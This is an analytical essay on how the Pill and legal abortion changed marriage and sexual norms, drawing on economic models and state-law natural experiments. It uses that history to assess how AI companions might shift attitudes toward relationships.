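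Once contraception and abortion are available, the 80% can protect themselves and no longer need the promise. A man who dislikes being asked for one can easily find a partner who will not ask. The other 20% have not changed what they want or what they do about pregnancy, but they have lost their bargaining power. They must either have sex without a promise or risk losing the man. Some become single mothers, so births outside marriage rise even though contraception has improved.

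Brookings' *An Analysis of Out-of-Wedlock Births in the United States* (1996), a summary of the research for general readers, identifies three groups of women who lost out in this way: those who wanted children, those who objected to abortion on moral or religious grounds, and those who used contraception unreliably. The original paper compares them to hand-loom weavers, whose work lost its value when others adopted machines.

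Men's sense of obligation changed too. Once a woman could decide whether to have the child, some men concluded that a birth was her choice and therefore her responsibility. The stigma of single motherhood also weakened, because a birth outside marriage had been the visible sign that a couple had broken the rule against premarital sex, and it lost that meaning once most couples were breaking the rule. Among unmarried mothers who were still single three years after the birth, the share of babies kept rose from 28% in 1969 to 56% by 1984. Shotgun marriage declined more gradually, which Brookings attributes to the time men and women needed to learn what they could now expect of each other.

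The same summary attributes about 75% of the rise in white women's rate of first births outside marriage between 1965 and 1990, and about 60% of the rise among black women, to the decline in shotgun marriage. These percentages measure how much smaller the rise would have been if pregnant couples had kept marrying at the old rate. They do not show that contraception or abortion caused the decline in shotgun marriage.

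The timing gives some support to the theory for white women, whose rate of shotgun marriage began to fall around the time abortion and contraception became easier to get. Among black women the rate had started to fall earlier and did not change course around 1970. The economists attribute this to rising welfare payments, so their theory alone does not explain the trend among black women. Abortion may have mattered more than the Pill. Abortions among unmarried women rose from about 88,000 a year in the late 1960s to 561,000 a year in the early 1970s, while the share of unmarried women on the Pill when they first had sex rose from 6% to 15%.

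Greenwood and colleagues object, more basically, that nothing in the bargaining model makes a man keep his promise once the woman is pregnant. They suggest that stigma may have held him to it. If so, the bargain depended on the marriage norm from the start, and the model explains how one part of that norm weakened but assumes the rest.

Hoffman shows that the result does not depend on which women lose out. He assumes that all women want equally to avoid pregnancy, but that some cannot afford contraception, cannot get an abortion nearby or object to using either. Shotgun marriages still disappear, but the policy implications are very different. Social conservatives have cited the original model in favour of restricting contraception and abortion, although its authors said this would be counterproductive. In Hoffman's version, the obvious remedy for women who lack access is to make contraception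 cheaper and easier to get. Both versions predict the same rise in births outside marriage, so birth figures cannot show which is right.

### Waiting for a better match

Greenwood, Guner and Kopecky ask why people married later and why fewer married at all. In their model, a single person sometimes meets a possible partner and can either marry that person or keep looking. Single people can still have relationships, with or without sex. When sex carries a high risk of pregnancy, single life is less attractive, so people settle for a partner who is good enough. Better contraception makes single life more attractive, so people become choosier and marry later. Their marriages are better on average because they have turned down more poor matches.

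The economists compared 1900 and 2000. In their model, the two years differ only in contraception and, slightly, in survival rates, so contraception causes almost all of the modelled decline in marriage. The table compares that decline with the real one.

| American women | 1900, actual | 1900, model | 2000, actual | 2000, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median age at first marriage | 21.9 | 21.2 | 25.1 | 25.4 |
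| Ever married, aged 15–24 | 30% | 35% | 18% | 24% |
| Ever married, aged 25–34 | 77% | 74% | 70% | 56% |
| Ever married, aged 35–44 | 89% | 89% | 87% | 75% |

For the youngest women, the fall in the model is 96% as large as the actual fall. For women aged 25 to 34 it is more than twice as large (17 percentage points against an actual 7), and for the oldest group it is about six times as large (14 points against 2). Either the model overstates the effect of contraception, or something it leaves out kept women marrying in their thirties and forties. The economists also used figures from 1900 and 2000 to calibrate the model, so neither year is an independent test of it.

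### Other models fit the same decline

Other explanations fit the decline in marriage about as well as contraception does. Greenwood and colleagues describe a model in which the rise in women's pay relative to men's accounts for almost 90% of the growth in the share of single women since the mid-1970s. In another model, better household appliances account for a significant part of the fall in marriage, because running a home no longer took a full-time housewife. These models cover different periods and measure different things, so their percentages cannot be added. But if contraception and wages are each said to explain nearly all of the decline, at least one of the estimates is too high.

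Economists can test only the causes they include in a model. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues chose their equations so that general growth in incomes would have no effect on premarital sex, because living standards had risen for three centuries before 1900 without any such effect. They also left out welfare payments. Yet in their model, halving the earnings that a mother loses because of a birth raises the share of girls who have premarital sex from 64% to 90%, with no change in contraception. Any development that made life easier for single mothers could therefore have weakened the norm as well.

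Even the direction of birth control's effect on marriage was once in doubt. In 1955 the sociologists Ogburn and Nimkoff, whom Greenwood and colleagues quote, thought it would probably lead couples to marry earlier, since they could delay having a baby and the wife could keep her job. They also saw that it might discourage marriage by letting people have sex without marrying. They preferred the first idea partly because Americans were marrying younger at the time. Separating the effect of contraception from other causes requires different evidence, such as a comparison of similar women who got access to it at different times.

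## Theoretical arguments: which mechanisms carry over to AI partners

Most economic explanations of the sexual revolution start from the risk of pregnancy. Anyone who uses that history to predict the future of artificial intimacy therefore has to find a mechanism in it that doesn't depend on pregnancy.

### Three predictions from the same history

The economist Marina Adshade makes the comparison most directly. In *How Sex Robots Could Revolutionize Marriage—for the Better*, which she adapted from a 2017 book chapter, she writes that past changes in sex and marriage offer "a kind of blueprint" for what sex robots will do. She considers household technology as well as contraception. Electricity, frozen food and microwave ovens made a full-time housewife less necessary, so people could choose a spouse for companionship, love and sex. She argues that these technologies also helped people accept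 same-sex marriage, though nobody bought them for that purpose, because once husbands and wives no longer needed different skills, it was easier to see that they did not need to be of different sexes.

Adshade expects sex robots to separate sex from marriage. More young adults would stay single, but those who married could choose a spouse for other qualities, which would make their marriages better. Couples might also come to treat monogamy as a personal preference. For this to happen, the robots would have to be good, cheap and widespread, and attitudes would have to be changing already. She thinks attitudes were already changing when demand for sex outside marriage drove the adoption of birth control. Her account of birth control fits the reports from Lawrence, Kansas, where students wanted the Pill before most doctors would prescribe it to them.

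Danaher's version, in *Uncoupling Cost and Benefit*, is more general and more cautious. He uses "uncoupling" to mean that a technology separates a benefit from a cost that used to come with it. His possible examples include love and sex robots, artificial meat and automated driving. He thinks developers who promise intimacy without its burdens often oversimplify, because some benefits cannot be had without the costs. A friend's praise, for example, is worth something partly because the friend could have withheld it.

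Danaher suggests that if people could eat meat without killing animals, anyone who still ate slaughtered animals would need a better justification. He thinks the choice between human and artificial intimacy could also become a moral one. People might then disapprove of some human relationships that they now tolerate, such as those in which one partner stays only for sex or company while the other hopes for more.

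Spar and her co-author Aryanna Garber expect marriage rates to keep falling as people get sex, children and financial security outside marriage. They expect some communities to react by holding more firmly to traditional marriage, with purity pledges and "trad wife" marriages. For everyone else, they expect marriage to become mainly about love. In the Harvard Gazette podcast *Is marriage worth saving?* (2026), Spar said, "now the only reason to be married is because you love someone."

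If she is right, AI companions differ from the earlier technologies, which took away the practical reasons for marrying and left love. AI companions imitate love, so they would compete with the last reason to marry if people found the imitation convincing. Otherwise, marriage would stay roughly as it is.

The same history has therefore led to forecasts of better marriages, of fewer but more loving marriages, and of a new moral choice whose direction is unclear. Choosing between these forecasts requires looking at how the change worked.

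### How a technology changes a moral rule

Danaher and Sætra (2023), in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, list six ways in which technology can alter what people think is right or good:

1. It adds options. Mechanical ventilators could keep a body alive after the brain had stopped working, which raised the question of whether surgeons might take its organs.
2. It changes the cost of an option. Their example is contraception.
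3. It makes new relationships possible, with distant people or with machines.
4. It changes what people expect of each other. Mobile phones took away the excuse of being out.
5. It shifts power within a relationship. Car buyers who could compare prices online no longer depended on what a salesman told them.
6. It changes how people see things. Ultrasound images showed the foetus as a separate being, and as a possible patient.

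All six mechanisms could apply to AI companions. Someone used to an AI's patient replies at any hour may expect more patience from a spouse, and someone who can get comfort from an AI may put up with less from them. But Danaher and Sætra use contraception to illustrate how technology can reduce the drawbacks of a choice, and robots to illustrate how it can create new relationships. In their summary, robot lovers give people access to companionship and pleasure but not to mutuality or respect. The Pill changed the risks of what people already recognised as sex, whereas people still disagree about whether an attachment to a chatbot is a relationship.

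Danaher and Sætra do not rank the mechanisms or estimate the size of their effects. They point out that one change in norms can cause another, unintended one. Their example, from Adshade's work on contraception, is that the acceptance of sex outside marriage also made births outside marriage less shameful. Similarly, AI companions might improve the standing of people who live alone more than that of AI companions themselves.

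The philosophers Hopster, Arora and colleagues (2022), in *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs*, look more closely at what people give up by following a norm. They use the word "payoff" for everything a person values about the result of an action, including money, reputation and the welfare of others. When a technology changes the payoff for many people at once, they may reconsider a rule they had followed out of habit. Change can be especially quick if people already believe their behaviour is wrong but would have to give up too much to stop. For example, a man who feels guilty about eating meat but cannot give it up could switch to a good artificial steak without any persuasion.

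Few users of AI companions seem to be in that man's position. A wife who is tempted to have an affair but thinks it would be wrong might talk to a chatbot as the lesser evil. But most lonely people lack human company for reasons other than conscience. An AI companion gives them a new comfort but does not help them live up to a belief they already hold, so AI companions probably won't gain approval quickly in this way.

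Hopster and colleagues also suggest that duelling ended in Britain partly because it no longer marked a man as a gentleman. Gentlemen had fought with swords, which took training, but later used pistols, which took much less, so tradesmen and businessmen could duel as well. Shoemaker, the historian whose figures they use, rejects this explanation because the vast majority of duellists were still gentlemen. Even if he is right, the reputation of an act often depends on who is known to do it. Having an AI companion could gain a better reputation if popular and happily married people admitted to it.

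Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink (2025) argue in *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, a reply to Danaher and Sætra, that a technology usually affects morality through the concepts people use to describe it. Ventilators created a new physical state, but only the concept of "brain death", which spread after a Harvard committee's 1968 report, settled what doctors could do with a patient in that state. Old concepts can also slow change. If people keep using "moral agent" only for human beings, a very capable machine will not change their minds about what it is owed.

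With AI companions, the relevant concepts are ordinary ones such as "partner", "cheating" and "single". Suppose a husband confides in a chatbot every night. If his friends class the chatbot with diaries and video games, they will not consider him unfaithful, but they will not take his attachment seriously either. If they class it as a partner, they may take the attachment seriously but also conclude that he is cheating on his wife. Classing chatbots as partners would therefore give these relationships more dignity, but it would also make some of them look like infidelity.

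While people are unsure which concept applies, they do not know which rule applies. In *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change*, Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel think this uncertainty explains why some technologies set off bitter arguments while other moral changes pass calmly. They add that the arguments can begin before anyone has used the technology, and that an unsettling prospect may make people hold more tightly to their existing values.

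### What could replace pregnancy

The six mechanisms in the table come from the economic models and the philosophical literature. The table overlaps with Danaher and Sætra's list but divides the mechanisms differently, to separate what depended on pregnancy from what did not.

| Mechanism | Did it depend on pregnancy? | Possible counterpart with AI companions | What would show it at work |
|---|---|---|---|
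| Lower cost | Yes. The main cost that fell was the risk of a birth. | Less rejection, conflict and effort than with a human partner | Use rises as companions improve, and disapproval falls first among people with most to gain |
| Less socialisation | Yes. Parents taught shame to prevent a birth. | Parents worry that a child will become dependent or never find a partner | Parents warn their children less as companions improve |
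| Lost bargaining power of non-users | Yes. Women lost the promise of marriage in case of pregnancy. | A human partner competes with a companion that asks for little | People who dislike companions start to tolerate a partner's use of one |
| Visible example | No | Friends and relatives say that they have one | Approval rises among non-users after they learn that someone they know has one |
| New kinds of relationship | No | An attachment to a machine, with its own benefits and rules | Users develop rules that do not copy those for human couples |
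| Changed concepts | No, though contraception helped to separate the idea of sex from that of reproduction | New meanings for "partner", "cheating" and "single" | Couples, courts and survey-takers start to classify companions differently |

Economists have built quantitative models of the mechanisms that depended on pregnancy. The support for the mechanisms that did not depend on it is mostly argument and historical cases. The visible example of other people is a partial exception, because Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues included it in their model, but it had only a small effect there. The mechanisms that transfer most easily to AI companions are therefore the ones with the least evidence about their strength.

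The bargaining mechanism could also work in the opposite direction. A woman whose boyfriend can turn to a chatbot whenever she asks something difficult of him may lose leverage, as women who wanted a promise of marriage did after the Pill. But she can see what she is competing with and has a reason to encourage others to disapprove of it. People who lose out to a technology may give in or become its most determined opponents.

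### Why zero risk is a problem for the comparison

In the model of parents and daughters, teaching a girl to feel ashamed has no benefit if there is no risk of pregnancy, however terrible a birth would be. AI companions cannot cause pregnancy, so they should carry no stigma if pregnancy is the only reason for it. Yet in a survey reported in the Institute for Family Studies' *AI Lovers Are Coming, But We Don't Have to Accept Them*, 74% of young Americans were uncomfortable with AI romance or thought it unethical.

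Homosexuality is a problem for this account because sex between two men or two women cannot cause a pregnancy, yet Western societies condemned it and often made it a crime. Hopster and colleagues suggest that contraception still helped to weaken this condemnation. Once so many heterosexual couples were having sex without intending to have children, it was hard to argue that sex was legitimate only if it could produce them. Contraception thus weakened a norm against people who had no use for it by undermining the argument for that norm.

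The acceptance of same-sex couples may be a better precedent for AI companions than the acceptance of premarital sex, since the stigma did not come from a risk that the technology reduced. But it took decades and an organised movement, which gives little reason to expect quick or effortless change. Both members of a same-sex couple also have families and friends who may come to accept them, while an AI companion has no relatives.

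The economists' reasoning could be applied to a harm other than the birth, such as a son never finding a human partner. Suppose his parents think there is a 5% chance of this if he uses a clumsy companion and a 20% chance if he uses an excellent one. In the simplest version of the calculation, discouraging him is worth four times as much to them in the second case. Better contraception made the feared outcome less likely. If better companions make it more likely, the model that explains why stigma fell after the 1960s would predict that stigma against AI companions will grow as they improve.

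### What people object to, and whether better technology helps

Many objections to AI partners come down to the claim that the AI isn't conscious. A chatbot produces affectionate sentences, but as far as anyone knows it feels no affection. Better technology can make the sentences more convincing without settling whether the chatbot feels anything. If it did produce a companion with real feelings, a new objection would arise. *Intentionality but Not Consciousness* (2019) describes the worry that programming conscious beings to meet our needs would amount to "Slavery 2.0". A company could therefore answer either objection only by strengthening the other.

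Some people look down on users of AI companions because they assume that anyone who talks to a machine has failed to find a person. That assumption looks correct if only isolated people admit to having a companion, but once a wide range of people admit to it, having one is weak evidence of such a failure. Better technology matters only indirectly, by attracting people who have other choices. Of all the objections, this one seems the most likely to fade as the comparison with the Pill predicts.

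Infidelity is different, because a better AI companion is a more serious rival. A wife may not take it seriously when her husband flirts with a crude chatbot, but she will probably mind more if he prefers its conversation to hers. Adshade thinks that sex robots could lead people to accept married partners who have sex with others, which would remove the objection by changing what fidelity requires. That would be a separate change in norms, and acceptance of AI companions could hardly rely on it.

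The Institute for Family Studies also objects to who profits, writing that if machines replace human love, "only predatory Big Tech companies will benefit". A drug company profited from the Pill too, but an AI companion can also talk to the customer and learn what keeps her subscribing. Making companions more lovable would not answer this objection, because a better companion would give the company that owns it more influence over the user. Regulation might answer it, as might companions that people run on their own computers.

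The last common objection is that AI companions will lead to fewer births. In *The Impacts of Digital Technology on Human Relationships* (2026), the conservative Ethics and Public Policy Center (EPPC) blames smartphones, social media, pornography and AI chatbots for declines in sex, marriage and fertility. The American marriage rate fell from 9.8 per 1,000 people in 1990 to 6.5 in 2018 and 6.1 in 2023. About nine-tenths of that fall came before 2018, when hardly anyone had an AI companion, so companions cannot have caused most of it, though they could still make it worse.

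This objection also reverses the incentive the economists describe for churches and states, which had less reason to stigmatise premarital sex as contraception improved. A government worried about low birth rates has more reason to discourage AI companions as they get better.

*Love(rs) in the making* examines the Campaign Against Sex Robots, whose supporters fear that people who get used to a partner with no needs will lose empathy for human beings. If they are right, making the robots more realistic would not help, because a lifelike partner that never refuses may be worse practice for human relationships than an obvious toy.

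Other arguments would apply even to a flawless machine. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026), its fellow Inyoung Cheong considers future companions far more capable than today's and still thinks marriage should remain between human beings. In Cheong's view, marriage creates kinship and obligations beyond the couple. A husband has in-laws who may one day need his help and who may help look after him, but even a more capable AI companion would not bring a family.

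### Touch, children and jealousy

The comparison is also limited because chatbots have no body. The marriage norm was a rule about sex, while an AI companion for now supplies talk and attention. Robots may eventually provide physical contact, and Adshade's predictions are about robots.

A chatbot cannot be a child's biological parent. Adshade expects people to go on wanting to raise children with another human being, even if they get sex elsewhere. Spar notes that a single person can already have a child using reproductive technology, and with less stigma than before. A woman could therefore use a sperm donor and have an AI companion, but she would still have no partner to help care for the baby at night.

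Danaher lists jealousy among the drawbacks of intimacy. An AI companion reduces it for the user, who need not fear that the chatbot will leave for someone else, but not for the user's husband or wife, who may become jealous of the chatbot. The Pill, by contrast, protected both members of a couple from an unwanted child.

### Substitute or complement

The effect of AI companions on marriage depends partly on whether people use them as substitutes or complements. A substitute replaces another good, as margarine replaces butter, while a complement increases demand for it, as cheap printers lead people to buy more ink. Adshade argues that sex may be a complement to the other things a married couple produce together, including a home and children. If so, easier access to sex through robots would make marriage more attractive and might reduce divorce. In a 2018 UBC News interview, *Robot sex could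 power up marriage*, she said that robots would help people stop expecting everything from one person.

Spar has the same complaint about marriage, calling it absurd to expect one person to be lover, soulmate and co-parent forever. But her remedy is to rebuild friendships, clubs and other human institutions, and she worries that people are retreating into their phones. Both women want people to ask less of marriage. An AI companion might help a couple do that while also keeping them away from the clubs Spar wants to rebuild.

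Adshade finds reassurance in history. When latex condoms and early intrauterine devices appeared, commentators predicted that men would stop marrying. The psychologist John B. Watson told readers of *Cosmopolitan* that this would happen in fifty years. By the late 1920s and the 1930s, Adshade writes, couples were marrying at higher rates than in earlier decades. She adds that in 2012, 81% of 45-year-old men and 86% of 45-year-old women had married at least once.

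These examples are a poor guide to AI companions, which can take a human partner's place. Contraceptives are complements to human partners almost by definition, and they made relationships with people safer. The 2012 figures also describe people born in the 1960s, who were adults long before AI companions were available.

Adshade also relies on Le Châtelier's principle, which says that removing a constraint on a choice cannot make the best available outcome worse. By this argument, people who no longer need a sexually compatible spouse can still choose one, so they cannot end up with a worse marriage. This holds for a person choosing alone from a fixed set of options, but marriage takes two people, and each one's options depend on what the other can get elsewhere. In the bargaining model of Akerlof and colleagues, contraception and abortion gave most women more choices but left women who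 did not want to use them worse off.

The sociologist Mark Regnerus treats the new options as substitutes. *Love in the Time of Individualism* (Beck, 2017) explains his "cheap sex" thesis. Regnerus describes a market in which men want sex and women control access to it, so men once had to offer commitment, fidelity and resources in return. He argues that because of contraception, dating apps and pornography, men now have to offer less. They therefore put less effort into relationships, and couples marry later or not at all.

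The EPPC report says that the share of American adults having sex weekly fell from 55% in 1990 to 37% in 2024. This does not fit the thesis very well, which seems to imply that people would have more sex, because people usually consume more of something when it becomes easier to get. Regnerus could answer that pornography has replaced some of that sex, or that fewer people are now married and married people have more sex than single people. Either answer might be right, but if easier access to sex can explain both more sex and less sex, the trend in how often people have sex cannot confirm the thesis.

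Beck's main criticism is that Regnerus leaves out companionship and attention, which men and women also want from each other. She suggests these should become more valuable as people become more isolated. Writing in 2017, she did not consider that software might supply them. An updated thesis would be about attention becoming easier to get, and it would no longer need the claim that men want sex more than women do, since anyone can want to be listened to. It would also mean that AI companions compete with marriage more directly than sex robots do, because Adshade expected companionship to remain one of the reasons people marry.

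The two views imply different outcomes. If companions are substitutes, single people who start using one should go on fewer dates afterwards, and couples should separate more often. If they are complements, dating should increase or relationships should last longer. Researchers could test this after a sudden price rise or the closure of a popular service by checking whether former users went back to human company. Comparing users with non-users would not be enough, because people may turn to a chatbot after they have already given up on dating. The effect may also differ between people, since the same chatbot could help a shy man practise for a date but replace dating for another man.

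### Is the love deficient?

Sætra raises a deeper objection in *Loving robots changing love* (2021), using the psychologist Abraham Maslow's distinction between "deficiency love", which comes from a person's own unmet needs, and "being love", which values the other for their own sake. A robot built to love its owner offers what Sætra calls "one-sided worship" and requires nothing in return, so the owner gets used to love based on convenience and control. Sætra worries that people will start to expect this from each other, and that the meaning of love will change to match what robots can do.

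*Online dating and love robots* makes the related argument that technology may undermine commitment, security and care, which it treats as valuable features of romantic love. People value a partner's loyalty partly because the partner could have left and chose to stay, so a companion that cannot leave may lack some of what they value, even if it might seem to offer perfect security.

Philosophers have replied in several ways. Danaher has argued elsewhere that relationships with robots could have the same kind of value as relationships with people. Others hold that even if they can't, such relationships may have a value of their own, as friendship with a pet does. In *From Sex Robots to Love Robots*, Nyholm and Frank argue that mutual love with a robot is possible in principle but hard to achieve, so they concede a good deal about existing machines. One might also object that plenty of human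 love is needy and one-sided, and that a lonely person may have to choose between a deficient love and none.

The last point is stronger for an individual than for a society. In an earlier paper about caregiving machines, Sætra (2020) warned that the reasoning in favour of them implies that everyone would be best off wired to a computer that kept them perfectly satisfied. Anyone horrified by that prospect must think that something besides satisfaction matters. Better technology does not remove this objection, because it only makes the satisfaction more complete.

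People may stop disapproving of AI companions even if Sætra's criticism of robot love is sound. If he is right that robots could change what people mean by love, later generations may see nothing deficient about these companions. He even allows that people might end up living "up" to robot ideals.

### When a promised uncoupling fails

The comparison with the Pill assumes that AI companions do what their makers claim, as the Pill mostly did. The Pill had side effects, including a higher risk of stroke, but women who took it properly rarely became pregnant, which was the claim that mattered for sexual norms.

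Danaher contrasts the Pill with opioid painkillers, which drug companies have repeatedly claimed to have made safe. In the late 1800s Bayer sold heroin as a less addictive alternative to morphine. In 1996 Purdue Pharma launched OxyContin, with a coating that released the drug over twelve hours and was supposed to prevent the high that leads to addiction. Users easily got round the coating. About 500,000 Americans have died from opioid abuse since 1996, though OxyContin was only one of the causes.

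Danaher suggests, while calling the idea speculative, that attitudes toward opioids changed twice. At first, doctors prescribed them more freely and patients felt less shame about taking them. When the drugs didn't live up to their promise, the shame returned, and people came to see refusing them as courageous. Institutions removed the name of the Sackler family, which owned OxyContin's maker, Purdue, from buildings and exhibitions. Danaher thinks that taking opioids may now be more morally contested than it was before OxyContin.

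AI companions are supposed to provide closeness without the usual burdens. They would fail to do so if many users became dependent on them, grew lonelier over the years, or grieved when a company altered or shut down a companion they loved. Danaher and Sætra hypothesize that technologies often reduce the immediate burdens of a choice and increase its long-term burdens, as cheap flights did before most people thought about the climate. Attitudes might take longer to reverse with companions than they did with opioids, because coroners can count overdoses, but it is hard to say how much of a person's loneliness at forty is due to a chatbot they started using at twenty.

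Early approval of AI companions would therefore not show that they were following the path of the Pill. In the late 1990s, doctors' growing willingness to prescribe opioids would also have looked like an old taboo fading because technology had improved.

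## Natural experiments: how much the Pill itself changed

American states began letting young unmarried women consent to a Pill prescription at different times. This created a natural experiment, in which economists can compare women of the same age who lived under different laws. Most of the legislators were thinking about the draft and the vote rather than the Pill, so the timing of the laws should have little to do with how fast women's lives were already changing in each state.

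### Comparing early and late states

Suppose one state let 18-year-olds consent to medical treatment in 1971 and another did so in 1974. The table gives invented figures for the share of women in each state who married before age 23.

| | Born 1949 | Born 1954 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early state | 50% | 40% | −10 points |
| Late state | 48% | 41% | −7 points |
| Difference between the changes | | | −3 points |

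Early marriage fell by 10 points in the early state, but it also fell by 7 points in the late state, where an 18-year-old still needed a parent's permission. Economists therefore attribute only the remaining 3 points to the law. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that early marriage would have fallen by 7 points in both states if neither had changed its law. Researchers can't observe that directly, but they can check whether early marriage had been changing similarly in the two states before the early state changed its law.

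The subtraction removes anything that affected both states equally. This is useful for excluding a recession or the women's movement, but it also removes any effect the Pill had on the whole country.

### Marriage and careers

In *The Power of the Pill* (2002), Goldin and Katz applied this method to 60,714 female college graduates born between 1935 and 1957. They first checked that the laws affected who took the Pill. In a 1971 survey, about 11% of never-married women aged 17 to 19 had taken it, and the share was about 4 percentage points higher in the twelve states with the most permissive rules for minors.

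Of the graduates, 41% had married before they were 23. The share was 2 percentage points lower among women whose state had given minors access to the Pill by the time they were 18, and about 3 points lower with access by 17. The share fell by 8.7 points between women born in the 1940s and those born in the early 1950s. Goldin and Katz calculate that easier access could account for 24% to 37% of that fall.

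They also wanted to explain why women went from 10% of first-year law students in 1970 to 36% in 1980. Before the Pill, a woman starting a long professional training had to give up sex or risk a pregnancy that could end her studies. If she put off marriage until she qualified, many of the men she might have married would be taken. The Pill reduced the risk of pregnancy. It also led more couples to marry later, so more men were still single when she finished, even if she had never taken the Pill herself.

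Goldin and Katz estimate that the Pill can explain 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points of the 1.7-point rise between 1970 and 1990 in the share of college-educated women working as lawyers or doctors. This evidence is weaker than the marriage result because it compares successive generations across the whole country, and much else changed between them. Goldin and Katz think laws against sex discrimination took effect slightly too late to have started the change. They found the revival of feminism the hardest alternative explanation to assess.

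### First births and paid work

In a 2006 study of women in general, not just graduates, Martha Bailey found that early access to the Pill reduced the share of mothers who had their first child before 22 by at least 7 percentage points, from about half. Women with early access were also about 4 percentage points more likely to be in the labour force at ages 26 to 30 and about 2 points more likely at 31 to 35, with no clear difference after that. They eventually had about as many children as other women.

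The estimate for births was wrong. Bailey had lost her original code in a hard disk failure, and she could not reproduce her results when other researchers asked for it. In *Erratum and Addendum*, Bailey (2009) traces the problem to several errors that together gave the small group of women in the 1995 survey who had married more than once a hundred times its proper weight. The corrected effect is between 0.9 and 1.5 points.

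The correction did not change the estimates for paid work, but it made them harder to explain. If only about one woman in a hundred postponed her first birth, those delays can hardly have brought four more in a hundred into the labour force. Bailey replies that counting births before 22 misses some delays, such as a first birth at 20 instead of 18. When she looked at each age separately, she found a reduction of 1 to 1.2 points at ages 18 to 21 and almost none at younger or older ages. This is roughly the pattern to expect, because the laws mainly affected women aged 18 to 20.

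*The Power of the Pill for the Next Generation* (2012), by Elizabeth Ananat and Daniel Hungerman, uses census data on women born between 1920 and 1961 to study how the Pill changed which women had children. An earlier version estimated that births to women aged 14 to 20 fell by 21% in states where minors could consent to the Pill. In the published paper, the share of babies born into poor households rose at first, apparently because the women who postponed having children had better prospects. In the long run, women had about as many children as before, but more of the children had mothers with a college degree and fewer had divorced mothers.

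The 21% figure is probably too high. Myers (2012), in *Power of the pill or power of abortion?*, points out that Ananat and Hungerman did not account for young women's access to confidential abortions. The economist Melanie Guldi did account for it and found an 8% fall among white women aged 15 to 21, but the fall disappeared when she used monthly birth records instead of annual ones.

### Pill or abortion?

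Many states gave young women confidential access to the Pill and to abortion within a few years of each other. Researchers who measure only one may attribute the other's effects to it. Goldin and Katz controlled for whether abortion was legal, but not for whether an unmarried minor could get one without her parents' consent.

Myers therefore redated the changes using her review of state laws. Her dates for the Pill differ from Goldin and Katz's in 27 of the 51 jurisdictions (the states and the District of Columbia) and from Bailey's in 20. She recorded whether the Pill and abortion were each illegal, legal but available to minors only with a parent's consent, or available to minors on their own consent. She then calculated how much of her teens each woman had spent under each rule.

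The table shows estimates from Myers's 2012 draft of how abortion law affected women born between 1935 and 1958. Each effect is relative to women in states where abortion was illegal.

| Event before age 19 | Abortion legal, but minors need a parent's consent | Abortion legal, and minors can consent |
|---|---|---|
| First birth | −2.8 points | −5.0 points |
| Marriage | −4.1 points | −5.5 points |
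| Shotgun marriage | −3.2 points | −5.6 points |

Without legal abortion or the Pill, about 16% of women would have given birth before 19, so a 5-point reduction is nearly a third of that. The effect was much larger for black women (14.4 points) than for white women (3.6 points). Marriage and shotgun marriage fell by about the same amount, which suggests that abortion delayed marriage mainly by preventing shotgun marriages.

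In the same analysis, the Pill had little or no measurable effect on births or marriages. Where it was legal but unavailable to minors, women were 2 percentage points more likely to marry in their teens, possibly because marriage was a way to get the Pill.

Myers also reran the earlier studies. Keeping Goldin and Katz's data and method but correcting the dates of the laws reduced their 2-point effect on marriage to almost zero. Much of this disagreement is therefore about when each state changed its rules rather than about economic theory.

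Although the Pill was an effective contraceptive, it did not reduce births. Myers suggests this is because it made sex safer and more teenagers then had sex. A rough calculation shows how these changes could cancel out. Among women born in 1945, 31% had had sex by 18, and a sexually active woman had about a 63% chance of becoming pregnant in her first year. Multiplying the two gives a pregnancy rate of about 20% for the whole group. For women born in 1955, the chance had fallen to 49%, but 47% had had sex by 18, so the overall rate was about 23%.

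The calculation assumes that the number of women who went on to use the Pill was twice the number who said they were using it when they first had sex. In *Power of the Pill or Power of Abortion?*, World Bank economist Berk Özler called the argument plausible but "not completely persuasive".

In *The Power of Abortion Policy*, the published version of the study, Myers (2017) concludes that the Pill "fueled the sexual revolution" while access to abortion let large numbers of women delay marriage and motherhood. The evidence for the claim about abortion is stronger, since it comes from comparing states. The claim about sex relies on national trends because the public version of the survey that recorded women's first sexual experience did not identify their states.

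Those trends fit the claim. Between the women born in 1950 and those born in 1955, the share who had had sex before 18 rose by 12 percentage points, and so did the share who had been to a family planning service by that age. But teenagers who had already decided to have sex may have gone to the clinics for that reason, as some students in Lawrence, Kansas, did. The trends cannot show how many would have waited without access to the Pill.

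### Replies and later checks

The best evidence for the Pill's effect on births comes from women born before 1950, who were at least 21 when the first states legalised abortion on request in 1970 and so were too old for it to have affected them in their teens. Bailey found that early access to the Pill reduced these women's first births between the ages of 18 and 22 by 2 to 2.8 points, about twice the effect for the whole sample. However, this result depends on twelve states that changed their rules before 1970. Five of them had traditionally treated women as adults at a younger age than men, and economists disagree about whether that let a woman of 18 consent to medical treatment.

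Myers also found an effect of the Pill in one part of her data. Before 1973 many women travelled to New York, California or Washington, D.C., for an abortion, and 42% of the legal abortions performed in 1971 were for women from another state. When Myers included only states that had legalised abortion early or were more than 500 miles from these places, confidential access to the Pill reduced births before 19 by 2.4 points, compared with 6.4 points for abortion. The Pill probably prevented some births, but fewer than abortion did.

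Goldin and Katz argued that the Pill must have mattered more than abortion because far more women used it. In 1971, 17% of college women aged 18 and 19 had taken the Pill, while 2% had had an abortion. But the number of users is a poor measure of births prevented. A woman who takes the Pill instead of using condoms may not avoid any pregnancies by doing so, whereas almost every abortion prevents a birth that would have happened soon.

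Evidence on men's marriages gives Myers some support. In *Power of the Spillover*, an unfinished draft that uses Myers's dates, Fletcher and Venator compared men by whether women their age had access to the Pill and to abortion. Men were 15% less likely to be married by 20 if women their age could get a legal abortion at 18. Access to the Pill made no clear difference to when men married, though it slightly narrowed the age gap between husbands and wives.

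The career findings now look less secure too. *Power of the Pill?* (Deneault, 2024) used Myers's dates and recent census surveys to study women's education. With the traditional method, early access to the Pill appeared to raise the share of women who finished college by half a percentage point. That method sometimes compares states that are changing their law with states that have already changed theirs, which can distort the result if a law's effect grows over time. The effect disappeared with newer methods that avoid this problem. The study also found no consistent evidence that the Pill led more women to choose male-dominated subjects, which one might expect if it had opened up the professions.

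The evidence on abortion is also less certain than the table suggests. Deneault found that states that legalised abortion at different dates already had different trends in women's education, so comparing them may not isolate the effect of the law. Deneault did not study births or marriages, though, and Myers's estimates for those became larger when she allowed each state its own trend.

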